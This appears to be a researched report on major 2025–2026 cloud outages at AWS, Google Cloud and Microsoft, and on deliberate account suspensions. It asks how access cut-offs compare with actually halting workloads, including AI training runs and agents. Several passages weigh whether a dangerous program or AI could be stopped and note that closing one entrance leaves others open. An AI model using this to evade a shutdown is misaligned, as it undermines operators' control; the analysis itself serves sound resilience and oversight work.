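AWS reported failed launches, missing network settings and faulty load balancers only in Virginia. A much smaller set of failures reached customers elsewhere:

| What failed outside Virginia | Pacific time | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Redshift queries under IAM user accounts | 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM | Redshift looked up users' groups through IAM in Virginia |
| Console sign-in with the root login, or with a company login that went through AWS's general sign-in address | 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM | Sign-in depended on DynamoDB in Virginia |
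| Opening, reading and updating support cases | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM | An account system returned invalid data |
| Keeping copies of DynamoDB tables in step with Virginia | 11:48 PM to 2:32 AM | Changes could not pass promptly to or from Virginia |

At 1:15 AM, an hour before customers could reach DynamoDB again, a temporary measure reconnected some internal AWS services. The first two failures ended within ten minutes. Customers in Frankfurt had therefore depended on DynamoDB in Virginia only indirectly, through AWS's identity and sign-in systems.

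In the Redshift case, whether users could run queries depended on their type of login. If two analysts in Frankfurt had queried the same database during those 93 minutes, one with an IAM user account and the other with an account stored in the database, only the second would have succeeded.

The root login had already failed outside Virginia in December 2021, and AWS had not removed the dependency by 2025. For people who signed in through their employer's login system, AWS mentions failures outside Virginia only at its general sign-in address, so a company that had set up a regional address could probably still get in. AWS's summary is unclear on whether ordinary IAM users also had trouble signing in to consoles outside Virginia.

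The Support Center did switch to another region as AWS had intended, but the faulty account check described earlier kept customers out there too.

DynamoDB itself did better. Customers using global tables, a feature that keeps copies of the same data in several regions, could still read and write their copies outside Virginia, but changes took a long time to travel to and from Virginia. A shop that moved its customers to Oregon at midnight could have kept taking orders there, but it might not have seen the last few orders from Virginia until the copies caught up at 2:32 AM.

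Changes to permissions were less dependable. According to Sayer, AWS warned on its status page that global features relying on Virginia, such as IAM updates, might have problems, and announced their recovery about three hours after it began investigating. *How One AWS DNS Failure Cascaded Across Half the Internet* paraphrases AWS's notices, including one at 4:48 AM that mentions delays to policy updates in Organizations. By then, DynamoDB's record had been correct for more than two hours. A company trying to forbid a dangerous action in all its accounts at that moment might have found that the ban took effect late.

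Customers who had prepared a second site could avoid most of the trouble. Snowflake, a company that runs data services on several clouds, said that more than 300 of its customers' workloads moved to another region or provider within minutes and later moved back. Snowflake had kept up-to-date copies ready, and a person decided to switch and did so with a single command. Snowflake sells this feature, and theCUBE Research's *Special Breaking Analysis*, which reports the claim, gives no independent measurements.

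### Expired leases and expired credentials

According to AWS, a server on a machine with an expired lease kept running, but the machine needed a new lease before any server on it could be shut down, rebooted or otherwise change state. The fault that kept new servers from starting might therefore also have kept a customer from turning off such a server through EC2 until the managers restored the lease, which for some machines did not happen until 5:28 AM.

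A customer who could log in to the server directly could presumably still have ended a program running on it, because that involves only the server's own operating system. This would be practical for one server but much less so for thousands.

AWS could still terminate some servers during the outage. According to its summary, the changes waiting when the Network Manager resumed work at 5:28 AM included some for servers "terminated during the event". Some of these terminations may have happened early in the night, before the leases on the machines had run out, though AWS does not give their times or number. The terminations at Lambda do not show whether a server could be terminated while its machine had no lease, because they began at 7:04 AM, when every machine had a lease again. Between about midnight and 5:28 AM, whether a customer could shut down a given server through EC2 probably depended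 on which physical machine it was on.

Expired credentials did more damage than expired leases. When credentials expired on some Redshift nodes, the servers that a database runs on, Redshift's software ordered replacements, as designed, but EC2 could not supply them. The databases stayed in the "modifying" state and could not answer queries. AWS does not say whether the old nodes could have kept working if the software had not tried to replace them.

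Credentials that expire during a deliberate halt could set off the same chain of failures. Whoever ordered the halt could resume issuing credentials and still find the databases unavailable, because by then the databases would need new servers instead.

At 6:45 AM, AWS's engineers stopped more databases from joining the queue for replacement. New servers for the databases began launching at 2:46 PM, after AWS's official end time for the event. AWS restored the last databases at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 26 hours after it repaired DynamoDB's DNS record.

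## Google Cloud, June 2025: a faulty policy copied to every region in seconds

On 12 June 2025, four months before DynamoDB's record went blank, Google's systems copied one faulty entry to every Google Cloud region within seconds. Service Control, the program that checks requests in each region, crashed in all of them at almost the same moment. The regions failed together because they received the same entry, not because they depended on a service in one place, as AWS customers in Frankfurt had depended on Virginia. Customers' servers kept running, but Google rejected many of the requests that software around the world sent to its services.

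### How Service Control checks a request

Programs use a cloud service through its API (application programming interface), the set of commands the service accepts from other software. For example, a photo website sends Google's storage service one request to save a picture and another each time it fetches the picture for a visitor. Service Control checks the sender's permissions and quota before Google carries out either request.

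If the region in Iowa lost power, Service Control in Belgium could keep approving requests using its own data. But worldwide quotas are harder to divide by region. If Google halved a customer's quota and the change took an hour to reach Belgium, the customer could keep using the old limit there until it arrived. Google therefore kept the policies in Spanner, a database that copies changes between distant data centers almost instantly.

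### A new check that had never run

On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the new version one region at a time, so that engineers could stop if the first regions had trouble. Those regions had none, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy triggered it. No such policy existed yet, so the gradual release did not test the quota check.

The code could not handle missing data, so the whole program crashed when it looked for a value in a blank field. Google had also released the code without a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code switched off until engineers turn it on. Google normally turns on such flags region by region and project by project, starting with its own projects, and it said a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers.

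At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's preliminary report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), described it as an automated quota update. Google has not explained how the fields came to be blank. Service Control crashed when it read the policy, and crashed again after each restart because the faulty data was still there. Spare copies of the program did not help either, because they all ran the same code on the same data, like AWS's three Enactors four months later.

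To prevent such crashes, BTW Media's *One policy every region* suggests copying each new policy as inactive data, which could still reach every region in seconds. Each region would test the policy before activating it, and keep using the last good version if the test failed. Google has promised to copy such data gradually.

Quota changes had caused widespread trouble at Google before. In December 2020, according to BTW Media, automated quota management cut the capacity of Google's central identity system, causing a worldwide login outage. Two months later, changes to network quotas triggered a hidden fault in the system that configures Google's networks. Many existing servers kept working, but new ones could not get a working connection, and about 1,000 customer clusters had trouble adding machines. In both cases, an administrative limit affected far more than the use it was meant to control.

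### The red button

Google's programmers had given the new check its own off switch, which Google calls a "red button". It disabled only the part of Service Control that handled the new kind of policy. With that part off, the program no longer read the blank fields and could again approve or refuse requests.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes of the first crashes and had identified the cause within ten. The red button was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40 minutes, compared with seconds for the faulty policy.

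Evidence from a customer supports Google's account that the button worked. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and test code, also hosts websites for its users. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records that these sites went down completely and began to return at 11:44 AM, roughly 20 minutes after Google finished sending out the button.

Google has not explained why it took 25 minutes to get a prepared switch ready. BTW Media suggests that the switch may have depended on systems the outage had impaired, but offers no direct evidence. Google still responded faster than AWS did in December 2021, when engineers without monitoring data spent most of a day easing the congestion. Google's engineers knew which code to turn off and could do so without disabling anything else.

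### Why Iowa took longer

In Google's larger regions, the recovery caused a second problem. Many copies of Service Control restarted together, and all had to read the policy database. In Iowa (us-central1), they overloaded the database.

Service Control had no random delay to spread out requests from copies that restarted together. Suppose 6,000 copies restart at once and the database can answer 100 of them a second. The last copy would wait a full minute, and many would time out and retry. A longer delay before retrying does not help if it is the same for every copy, because they all retry together. If each copy instead waits a random time of up to two minutes, the database receives about 50 requests a second, which it can handle.

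Turning off the faulty code ended the crashes but did not make the restart orderly, so Google's engineers slowed the rate at which new copies started and sent some of the traffic to databases that span several regions. Google says the problem in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve. The other regions had recovered by 12:48 PM, about an hour and twenty minutes after the red button reached them.

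After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control and stopped its staff from sending out policies by hand.

### Three hours or seven and a half

Published accounts differ on how long the outage lasted because they count different events as its end. Google's preliminary report gives three hours, ending when Service Control was working again in every region. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives start and end times, also from Google, that are almost seven and a half hours apart, ending when the last product had recovered.

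Google (2025) recorded a disruption of about five hours on its separate dashboard for Gmail, Drive and its other office products. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025), which is based on measurements from outside Google, and GitLab's review both give durations close to the three-hour figure.

| Record | Pacific time | What had recovered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Google's preliminary report | 10:49 AM to 1:49 PM | Service Control in all regions |
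| GitLab | 10:50 AM to 1:46 PM | GitLab's own services |
| ThousandEyes | About 11:00 AM to 1:40 PM | Most applications it was testing |
| Google's office products | 10:58 AM to 4:00 PM | Gmail, Drive, Meet and others |
| Google Cloud's incident page | 10:51 AM to 6:18 PM | The last Google Cloud product |

Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models and returns their answers to customers' software, was the last product to recover. Some models from Google's ready-made catalog kept returning errors until 5:05 PM. Google then spent more than an hour restoring normal capacity in Belgium and Singapore. A customer using the service there could have had trouble for four and a half hours after Service Control recovered. Google did not say why capacity was low, but the service may have been unable to add or replace machines during the outage.

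### What happened to running servers

In *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, a thread on Google's customer forum, matthewnichols (2025) passed on a notice during the outage that the fault was "impacting all services". Google's preliminary report, published that night, was more precise: "Existing streaming and IaaS resources were not impacted." IaaS (infrastructure as a service) means rented servers, disks and networks, so virtual machines that were already running kept running.

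The same report lists Compute Engine, Google's server rental service, among the affected products. Both statements can be true if customers had trouble creating or changing servers while existing ones kept running. Converlens (2025), a Google customer, reported that its application servers and databases stayed up throughout and that its engineers could reach them.

Other customers' services failed even though their servers were running. The websites GitLab hosts went down because their files were in Google's storage service, and fetching each file required another request to Google. GitLab also had trouble starting the machines that test its users' code, so jobs piled up. Ventrata reported at 11:27 AM that its systems were operational, but 18 minutes later it warned that customers' online orders and payments were failing.

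The damage to a workload depended on how often it needed Google's services. A program training an AI model on data stored on its own disks might have noticed nothing until it tried to save its progress to Google's storage, while a website that fetched a stored picture for every visitor would have failed almost immediately.

A longer outage would probably have reached more of the running servers. BTW Media notes that in June 2019, automation mistakenly shut down part of the control plane for Google's network in several places. The network was statically stable for only a few minutes. It kept running without that part of the control plane, then withdrew the routes between some locations, and customers in several American regions lost data in transit for more than three hours.

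### A refusal of requests worldwide

Service Control failed closed, meaning that when it crashed, Google rejected the requests it could not approve, usually with error 503 ("service unavailable"). These included everyday requests, such as fetching a file, as well as requests to create or change something. The outage therefore came closer to a worldwide refusal of service than either of AWS's outages, in December 2021 and October 2025. During those, AWS's other regions kept checking permissions from their own copies of the data, and most everyday requests there went through. In June 2025, Google's regional checks failed in every region and for more than 70 Google Cloud products, including storage, DNS, the identity service and access to Google's Gemini AI models.

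Some requests still succeeded. Google described the errors as "increased" and customers' problems as intermittent. When ThousandEyes sent identical requests to the fitness service Fitbit from different parts of the world, some received normal answers while others received error 503 or no reply. Its requests to Spotify repeatedly received error 401 ("unauthorized").

From these codes, ThousandEyes inferred that Google's permission data was corrupted and that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a denial. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025), written on the day, also blamed the identity system. Google, which could see inside the system, describes a faulty quota policy and a crash in its full report. The variety of codes does not show which explanation is right, because each service between Google and the user can return its own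 error when a check fails. But it would have made the outage hard for customers to interpret. A company that saw only "unauthorized" might reasonably have wondered whether Google had suspended its account.

The refusals also spread to companies that were not Google customers. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, stores settings and login data for many of its products in a service called Workers KV. Cloudflare (2025) disclosed that an outside cloud provider hosted part of that storage. When the provider failed, Workers KV failed too, and customers worldwide had trouble with the affected products for 2 hours and 28 minutes. One of these products was Access, which companies use to control who can log in to their internal systems. A quota policy at Google could therefore have locked out an administrator whose servers were all on AWS.

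A smaller outage on 27 February 2026 involved an AI-specific check, the safety filter shared by all Gemini models on Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change reduced the filter's capacity, and customers' requests to every Gemini model began to fail with overload errors. The outage affected American regions and the worldwide address for Gemini, and lasted almost two hours, until engineers reversed the change. Google reported no fault in the models themselves.

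### Who could still act

Google's engineers could see the problem and change the system, but many of their customers could do neither. GitLab's alarms went off at 11:06 AM, and its staff soon suspected Google. They could not use Google's management console to open a support case, so they had to use email and the chat service Slack. GitLab's handbook was also down, and staff struggled to remember the emergency procedure and the customer number Google would ask for. Their monitoring data had gaps because GitLab kept it in Google's storage.

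GitLab ran its service in three zones, and all three had the same errors, so moving traffic between them would not have helped. Moving to another Google region would not have helped much, at least until recovery began, because the policy had reached every region. A customer needed a working copy of its service outside Google and a way to direct users there that did not depend on Google.

A customer who discovered a dangerous program on its Google servers at 11 AM could also have had its request to delete the servers rejected, leaving the program running.

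## Microsoft, October 2025 and November 2026: two worldwide outages

On 29 October 2025, servers crashed across Azure Front Door, the network through which users reach many of Microsoft's services and its customers' applications. On 12 November 2026, the gateway to Microsoft's email service failed. Both outages were worldwide, and in both the fault was between users and the services they were trying to reach.

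### How Front Door works

Suppose a furniture shop runs its website on Azure servers in Dublin and Singapore. When a buyer in Madrid visits, her browser connects to a nearby Front Door site instead of directly to Dublin, and a server there checks her request against the shop's security rules. The server sends back a stored copy of the page if it has one, and otherwise fetches the page from Dublin. *Azure Front Door*, by three Microsoft managers (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), puts the number of these sites at more than 210. If one site fails, the network sends buyers to another, and a backup group of sites takes over if a whole region fails.

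Microsoft copies every customer's settings to every site because any site may have to serve any customer. It takes two to three weeks to install a new version of Front Door's software, but it aimed to apply a customer's changed settings everywhere within five to ten minutes, as is usual in the industry. It sent the settings out in stages, first to test sites and then to growing groups of live ones. A protection system checked for errors and delays at each stage before letting the settings continue, but it had only minutes to detect a problem.

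### 9 October: a clean-up by hand

The first failure that month began on 7 October, when a customer's change triggered a defect in Front Door's control plane. The defect produced settings that the servers could not handle, and the protection system stopped those settings at an early stage, as designed. Two days later, engineers cleaned up the stuck record by hand, which bypassed the protection system and let the bad settings spread to the next group of sites, where they crashed servers.

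According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the clean-up began at 07:30 UTC, customers first had trouble at 07:50, and the outage ended at 16:00. The damage was mostly in Europe and Africa, where Tiwari and colleagues put the loss of availability at about 6 percent and 16 percent respectively. The outage stayed regional because the settings had not yet gone out to every site.

### 29 October: settings that passed every check

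Nobody bypassed the protection system on 29 October. The failure took five steps:

1. A series of changes to customers' settings passed through two versions of the control plane. Together, the two versions produced another set of settings that the servers could not handle.
2. The settings went out stage by stage. Each server loaded them, began to use them for new requests and reported success.
3. The protection system found no rise in errors or delays at any stage. When the settings had reached every site, it saved them as the "last known good" copy, the one it uses to undo a bad change.
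4. The servers then began to clear the old settings out of memory. A program must not discard settings that a request is still using, so Front Door's software keeps count of their users. The count had a hidden bug.
5. The bug crashed the master process, the program that manages all the others on a server. When it crashed, the whole server stopped handling traffic.

Unlike Google in June, Microsoft had sent out its faulty data gradually, with health checks at every stage, but the checks ended before the fault appeared. A longer wait between stages might have exposed it. Microsoft has since made the servers finish this work before they report success.

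The third step also made the automatic remedy useless, because restoring the "last known good" copy would have brought back the settings that caused the crashes. Engineers had to find an older version. They began reverting to it at about 16:00 UTC, a quarter of an hour after the outage started, according to ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025).

Even with good settings available, a crashed server took about four and a half hours to recover because it had to reload the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers. Meanwhile, the traffic of the crashed servers moved to the healthy ones and slowed many of them down, so Microsoft had to bring servers back gradually. The outage lasted eight hours and twenty minutes, from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 the next day.

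### The portal and the week without changes

The Azure Portal, the website where customers and Microsoft's engineers manage Azure, was also behind Front Door. At 17:26 UTC, an hour and 41 minutes into the outage, Microsoft rerouted the portal around Front Door. Until then, the engineers could not fully rely on their main management tool, much like AWS's engineers in December 2021.

Microsoft had seen this problem three weeks earlier. Its other review of the 9 October incident, also titled *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), records that engineers took the management portals off Front Door at about noon UTC. They moved the portals back that evening, and within four minutes the portals were failing again. The Azure Portal still depended on Front Door on 29 October.

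After the servers recovered, Microsoft stopped customers from changing their Front Door settings until 5 November while it added safeguards. Customers could not create, update or delete settings, or clear stored content, according to a Microsoft notice copied in IsDown's *Information* (2025). The furniture shop could keep selling all week, because Front Door kept using its existing settings. But if an attacker had found a hole in its website, the shop could not have added a Front Door rule to block the attack, or taken the site offline by deleting it from Front Door. It would have had to shut down its own servers.

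### Whether the machines behind Front Door kept running

They probably did, though Tiwari and colleagues do not say so outright. They describe crashes only on Front Door's own servers.

Measurements from outside Microsoft support this reading. Front Door refused some of ThousandEyes' test connections within about 10 milliseconds, too soon to have passed a request on to a customer's servers. Other requests reached Front Door but received error 503 or no answer. Working and broken sites were close together all over the world, a pattern that a power failure or a cut cable would not produce. ThousandEyes concluded that the requests were failing at Front Door and not in the services behind it.

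Microsoft's list of affected services is harder to interpret. It included App Service, which hosts websites, and Azure SQL Database. A database could be listed without having stopped, as with Compute Engine on Google's list in June. The list also included Entra ID, Microsoft's counterpart to AWS's IAM, so a program whose credentials expired that afternoon might have been unable to renew them. Tiwari and colleagues mention no such case.

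Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to users of its office products, also listed Windows 365, which rents out Windows desktops that run in Microsoft's data centers. An employee who had left a long calculation running on one of them might have been unable to open the desktop, but the calculation would probably have continued.

The furniture shop's second region would not have helped. Buyers reached both Dublin and Singapore through Front Door, so its failure cut them off from healthy servers in both regions. The shop could have changed its DNS record to send buyers straight to Dublin, if its DNS still worked and its servers accepted direct connections. Many companies would hesitate to do this because they would lose the protection of Front Door's security rules.

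### November 2026: the gateway to Exchange Online

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final report. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November, after clearing the delayed email.

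The official length is therefore 23 hours and 50 minutes, but many customers had a shorter outage. Redmond (2026) reported in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours.

The effects extended beyond offices to public services. British police forces could not receive crime reports online, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that British hospitals canceled operations and that courts in Singapore and the Philippines were disrupted.

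When a user opens Outlook, Microsoft's email program, it connects to a gateway server, which passes the request to Exchange Online, the service that holds the mailbox. Microsoft has two separate gateway systems, and many of its services can switch between them, but Exchange Online could use only one.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on these gateway servers. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with a change made only for the gateways, which it installed worldwide over several weeks. The defect caused no problems for three months. Then, under heavy load, too many parts of the program that accepts connections waited for the same lock, which used up the server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

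Newer machines were more vulnerable because they have more processor cores, which let more tasks compete for a lock at once. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that the company had mostly tested the change on weaker machines with fewer cores.

Three ordinary conditions then came together:

- Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna first blamed an unrelated problem from the day before, but the final report calls it planned maintenance.
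- At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a network fault in the eastern United States caused Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
- About fifteen hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

An invented example shows why the defect mattered so much. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, each at 60 percent of capacity. If 14 are out of service, the other 86 run at about 70 percent. Teams then adds enough traffic to fill six servers, which brings them to about 77 percent. Without the defect, the gateway could lose another 20 servers before running out of capacity. But if the defect freezes any server above 80 percent, losing just four more would push all the rest over that limit.

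### How the overload crossed regions

The fault was in a shared component, not in a single machine or location. Microsoft called the event a "global outage for the networking gateway that fronts many Microsoft 365 services", as quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026) explains that Microsoft had divided the gateway by region into thousands of units of capacity, with barriers to stop a failure in one region from spreading to the next. When servers froze, the traffic system sent their users to working servers, which then froze too. A separate fault had disabled the barriers, so the overload spread around the world. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step,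 how its major global outage happened* (2026), written after the final report, applies that figure only to North America.

Regions can also fail together when one region's users are rerouted to another. The defective code was already everywhere, but it had arrived gradually and caused no harm for three months. Microsoft's automatic rerouting, built to keep its services available, spread the overload from region to region. Google's London region had the same problem on a smaller scale the month before.

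### Why the repair took almost a day

For the first three hours, Microsoft's engineers were unsure of the cause. They did not establish until 19:20 UTC that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, later compared the response to a "fog of war" in a memo that Reuters reviewed. Diagnostic data was spread over several systems, and engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

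Restarting the servers helped only briefly. Each restarted server received so many waiting connections that it froze again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's usual rollback tools also did little to help, because they could not quickly remove a change that had been in place for months. Google's engineers had an easier fix in June 2025 because the new quota check had its own off switch.

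Microsoft therefore wrote a new update that restored the older code. The engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. They updated the servers in groups. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours into the outage, part of the gateway was running the older code.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because Microsoft could move them to the other gateway. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but features that needed Exchange Online data, such as calendars, did not.

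### What kept running in November

The evidence suggests that the outage did not affect Azure's rented servers. Microsoft listed 14 affected services, from email to printing, and Azure's server rental service was not among them, though the list may be incomplete.

Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, recorded about a hundred times the normal number of reports about Azure, according to Enikos.gr's *Microsoft* (2026). This seems to point the other way, but users report whatever they believe has failed, and someone who cannot open Outlook may well blame Azure.

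The mailboxes survived too. Email sent to them waited in queues until the gateway recovered, and Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost. It had extended Exchange Online's time limit for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours. Under the old limit, a message sent in the first minutes of the outage would have come close to expiring.

### What happened to AI services

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations affected. Both companies' status pages show that the damage was limited to their Microsoft 365 connectors, the software that lets an AI model read a user's email, calendar and files.

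OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) listed connectors and apps as the one affected part of ChatGPT. New connections could fail, and existing ones did not work as expected. The incident was still open after 11 hours, according to ITWeb's *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show*.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) warned at 17:52 UTC that its model Claude might be unable to reach mail, SharePoint, Teams chats and calendars. Anthropic's Outlook add-on also failed. Neither company reported that its models had stopped. Claude could still explain a contract that a user pasted into the chat, but it probably couldn't find the contract in her inbox.

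Some Claude users lost more than that on 13 November. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Claude presentan problemas para conectarse con Microsoft 365* (2026), people had trouble signing in to Claude's website and to Claude Code, its programming tool. Infobae gave no cause. The sign-in fault was probably Anthropic's own, because Anthropic reported it separately from the connector failure, which it had blamed on Microsoft, and released its own fix by about 11:05 UTC, five hours before Microsoft's outage ended. These users lost access to the model, which is different from the model ceasing to run.

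ITPro reported that many customers could not reach Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft said that Copilot remained largely accessible but lost some features that relied on Exchange Online. It did not report that the models behind Copilot had stopped.

### Cutting off access and stopping computation

In both outages, users lost access to services that, as far as the evidence goes, kept running. If a service is useful only for answering people, losing access to it may do as much damage as the service stopping. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses from the November outage at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia.

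A program that does not depend on outside requests, such as an AI training run with its data on local disks, would probably have kept running on 29 October. But its owner could not rely on the portal to shut it down until 17:26 UTC. Cutting off access to a dangerous program could also prevent its owner from shutting it down.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision, also need access to outside services. An agent that sorts a company's Microsoft 365 email had nothing to work on during the November outage, even if its model was running normally. Closing a connector can therefore stop an agent from acting through a service without touching the machines the agent runs on. In November, the same agent could still have used any tool that did not go through Microsoft 365.

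Other entrances also limit the effect on users. Microsoft restored the Azure Portal by routing its traffic around Front Door, and Teams by moving it to the second gateway. Exchange Online stayed down because it had no other entrance. Anyone trying to halt a service by closing its entrance would have to find and close all the others too, and the service's owner could open a new one while its machines were still running.

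Restoring access is easier than rebuilding stopped machines. The delayed email arrived once the gateway worked, whereas AWS needed more than a day to replace the Redshift servers whose credentials had expired. But after a deliberate halt, the operator would have to restore access slowly. In November, waiting connections repeatedly froze the gateway servers after they restarted, and a deliberate halt of the same length could leave just as many users waiting.

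## Deliberate cut-offs: suspended accounts and orders to shut down AI

Cloud providers have also cut customers off on purpose. In July 2025, Microsoft stopped serving an Indian oil refiner because of European sanctions. Two months later, it disabled cloud storage and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using. In both cases Microsoft acted on the customer's own subscriptions rather than on shared systems such as DNS or gateways, so it could leave everyone else's service running.

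### The account behind every region

A cloud account is the provider's record of a customer. It links the customer's resources to the people who may use them and to whoever pays the bill. Suppose the online shop from earlier keeps servers in Ireland and a working copy in Frankfurt, both under one account. The same access key opens both regions, and the same contract covers both. If the provider closes the account, it can refuse the shop's requests and shut down its servers in both regions, so the Frankfurt copy protects the shop against a flood in Ireland but not against the loss of its account.

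Opening a second account for the Frankfurt copy would limit the damage from a mistaken deletion, or from a thief who had the first account's password. It would probably not help if the provider no longer wanted the shop as a customer, because the provider could close both accounts. To guard against that, the shop needs a copy with another company.

Static stability doesn't help either, because it only protects against missing instructions, and closing an account is an instruction that a healthy control plane will carry out.

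### UniSuper: one deletion, two sites

UniSuper manages pensions for people who work in Australian higher education and research, and had more than 647,000 members in early 2024. It ran hundreds of virtual machines on Google Cloud. Google deleted UniSuper's systems there by mistake. According to TechSpot, UniSuper lost access to them on 2 May 2024 and came back online on 15 May.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the mistake to early 2023, when Google's staff set up a private cloud, a group of machines reserved for one customer, for UniSuper. UniSuper needed capacity in particular places, so the staff used an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool defaulted to a fixed one-year term, which nobody had expected. When the year was up, Google's systems deleted the private cloud. Google warns customers before deletions they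 request, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning.

According to Google's account, published on 24 May after an internal review, all the damage was in one region, in a single private cloud that stretched over two zones. An earlier joint statement with Google, issued on 8 May, could easily be read as describing damage in two regions. In it, UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicates in "two geographies" as a protection and that the deletion had removed both. UniSuper later added a note above the joint statement referring readers to Google's account for clarification.

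The "two geographies" were probably two zones. Google had an interest in making the accident look small, but it gave its account after the investigation and used terms with fixed meanings, and UniSuper now refers to that account. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* also gives the number of zones as two, but it was repeating Google's explanation without independent confirmation.

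If so, UniSuper's case shows that separate sites give no protection against a deletion when they belong to the same private cloud. It does not show one deletion spreading from region to region, though some readers of the joint statement may have thought it did. An account with resources in several regions has the same weakness on a larger scale, but UniSuper's account was not deleted, and its other private clouds also survived.

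Reports about the backups also conflict. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had lost access to its backups on Google Cloud. Google says the backups in its storage service in the same region survived and helped with the recovery. UniSuper credited backups it kept with another provider. If Google had closed the whole account, UniSuper would probably have lost access to the copies in Google's storage and had only those held by the other provider.

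UniSuper could not restart its machines because they no longer existed. Even with good backups, engineers from both companies worked around the clock for days to rebuild the machines, network settings, security rules and applications. Google has since retired the internal tool and checked every other private cloud for the same hidden deadline. It also described the safeguards it uses elsewhere, including "soft delete", which keeps deleted data for a while in case the customer needs it back. Anyone ordering a deliberate halt would want that safeguard too, because a halt that erases the workload is very hard to lift.

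### Nayara Energy: a suspension because of sanctions

Nayara Energy owns a refinery at Vadinar in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, and it has about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft is one of Nayara's owners. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia, and Microsoft then stopped serving the company.

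Microsoft made this decision itself. Nayara, an Indian company, argued that neither Indian law nor the law of the United States, where Microsoft is based, justified the suspension. It accused Microsoft of acting solely on a "unilateral interpretation" of European rules.

Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In a statement in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company complained that Microsoft was also restricting Nayara's access to its own data and to products it had paid for in full. It temporarily turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for its communications.

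Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to Monday 28 July and the return of full service to 10 AM on Wednesday 30 July, which would make it about two days long. But the suspension may well have begun earlier, because the Delhi High Court issued notice on Nayara's petition that same Monday, and few companies could lose their email, prepare a lawsuit and bring it before a judge in one day.

The refinery kept running at a lower rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Microsoft's suspension was a separate problem. The services named in these reports are mainly office tools, so the case is poor evidence of what happens to rented servers when a provider suspends a customer.

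Microsoft restored the services before the court heard the case. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara then withdrew its petition. Nayara described the result as a decision in its favor, but the judge had only recorded that the immediate complaint was resolved and allowed the company to return to court if the trouble recurred. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. In a statement in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, Microsoft stressed its commitment to customers in India and elsewhere.

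Nayara got its services back far faster than UniSuper did. Microsoft had withheld access, and nothing in the reports suggests that it deleted anything, so there was probably little to rebuild.

### An Israeli intelligence unit: some subscriptions and not others

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, fifty days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services".

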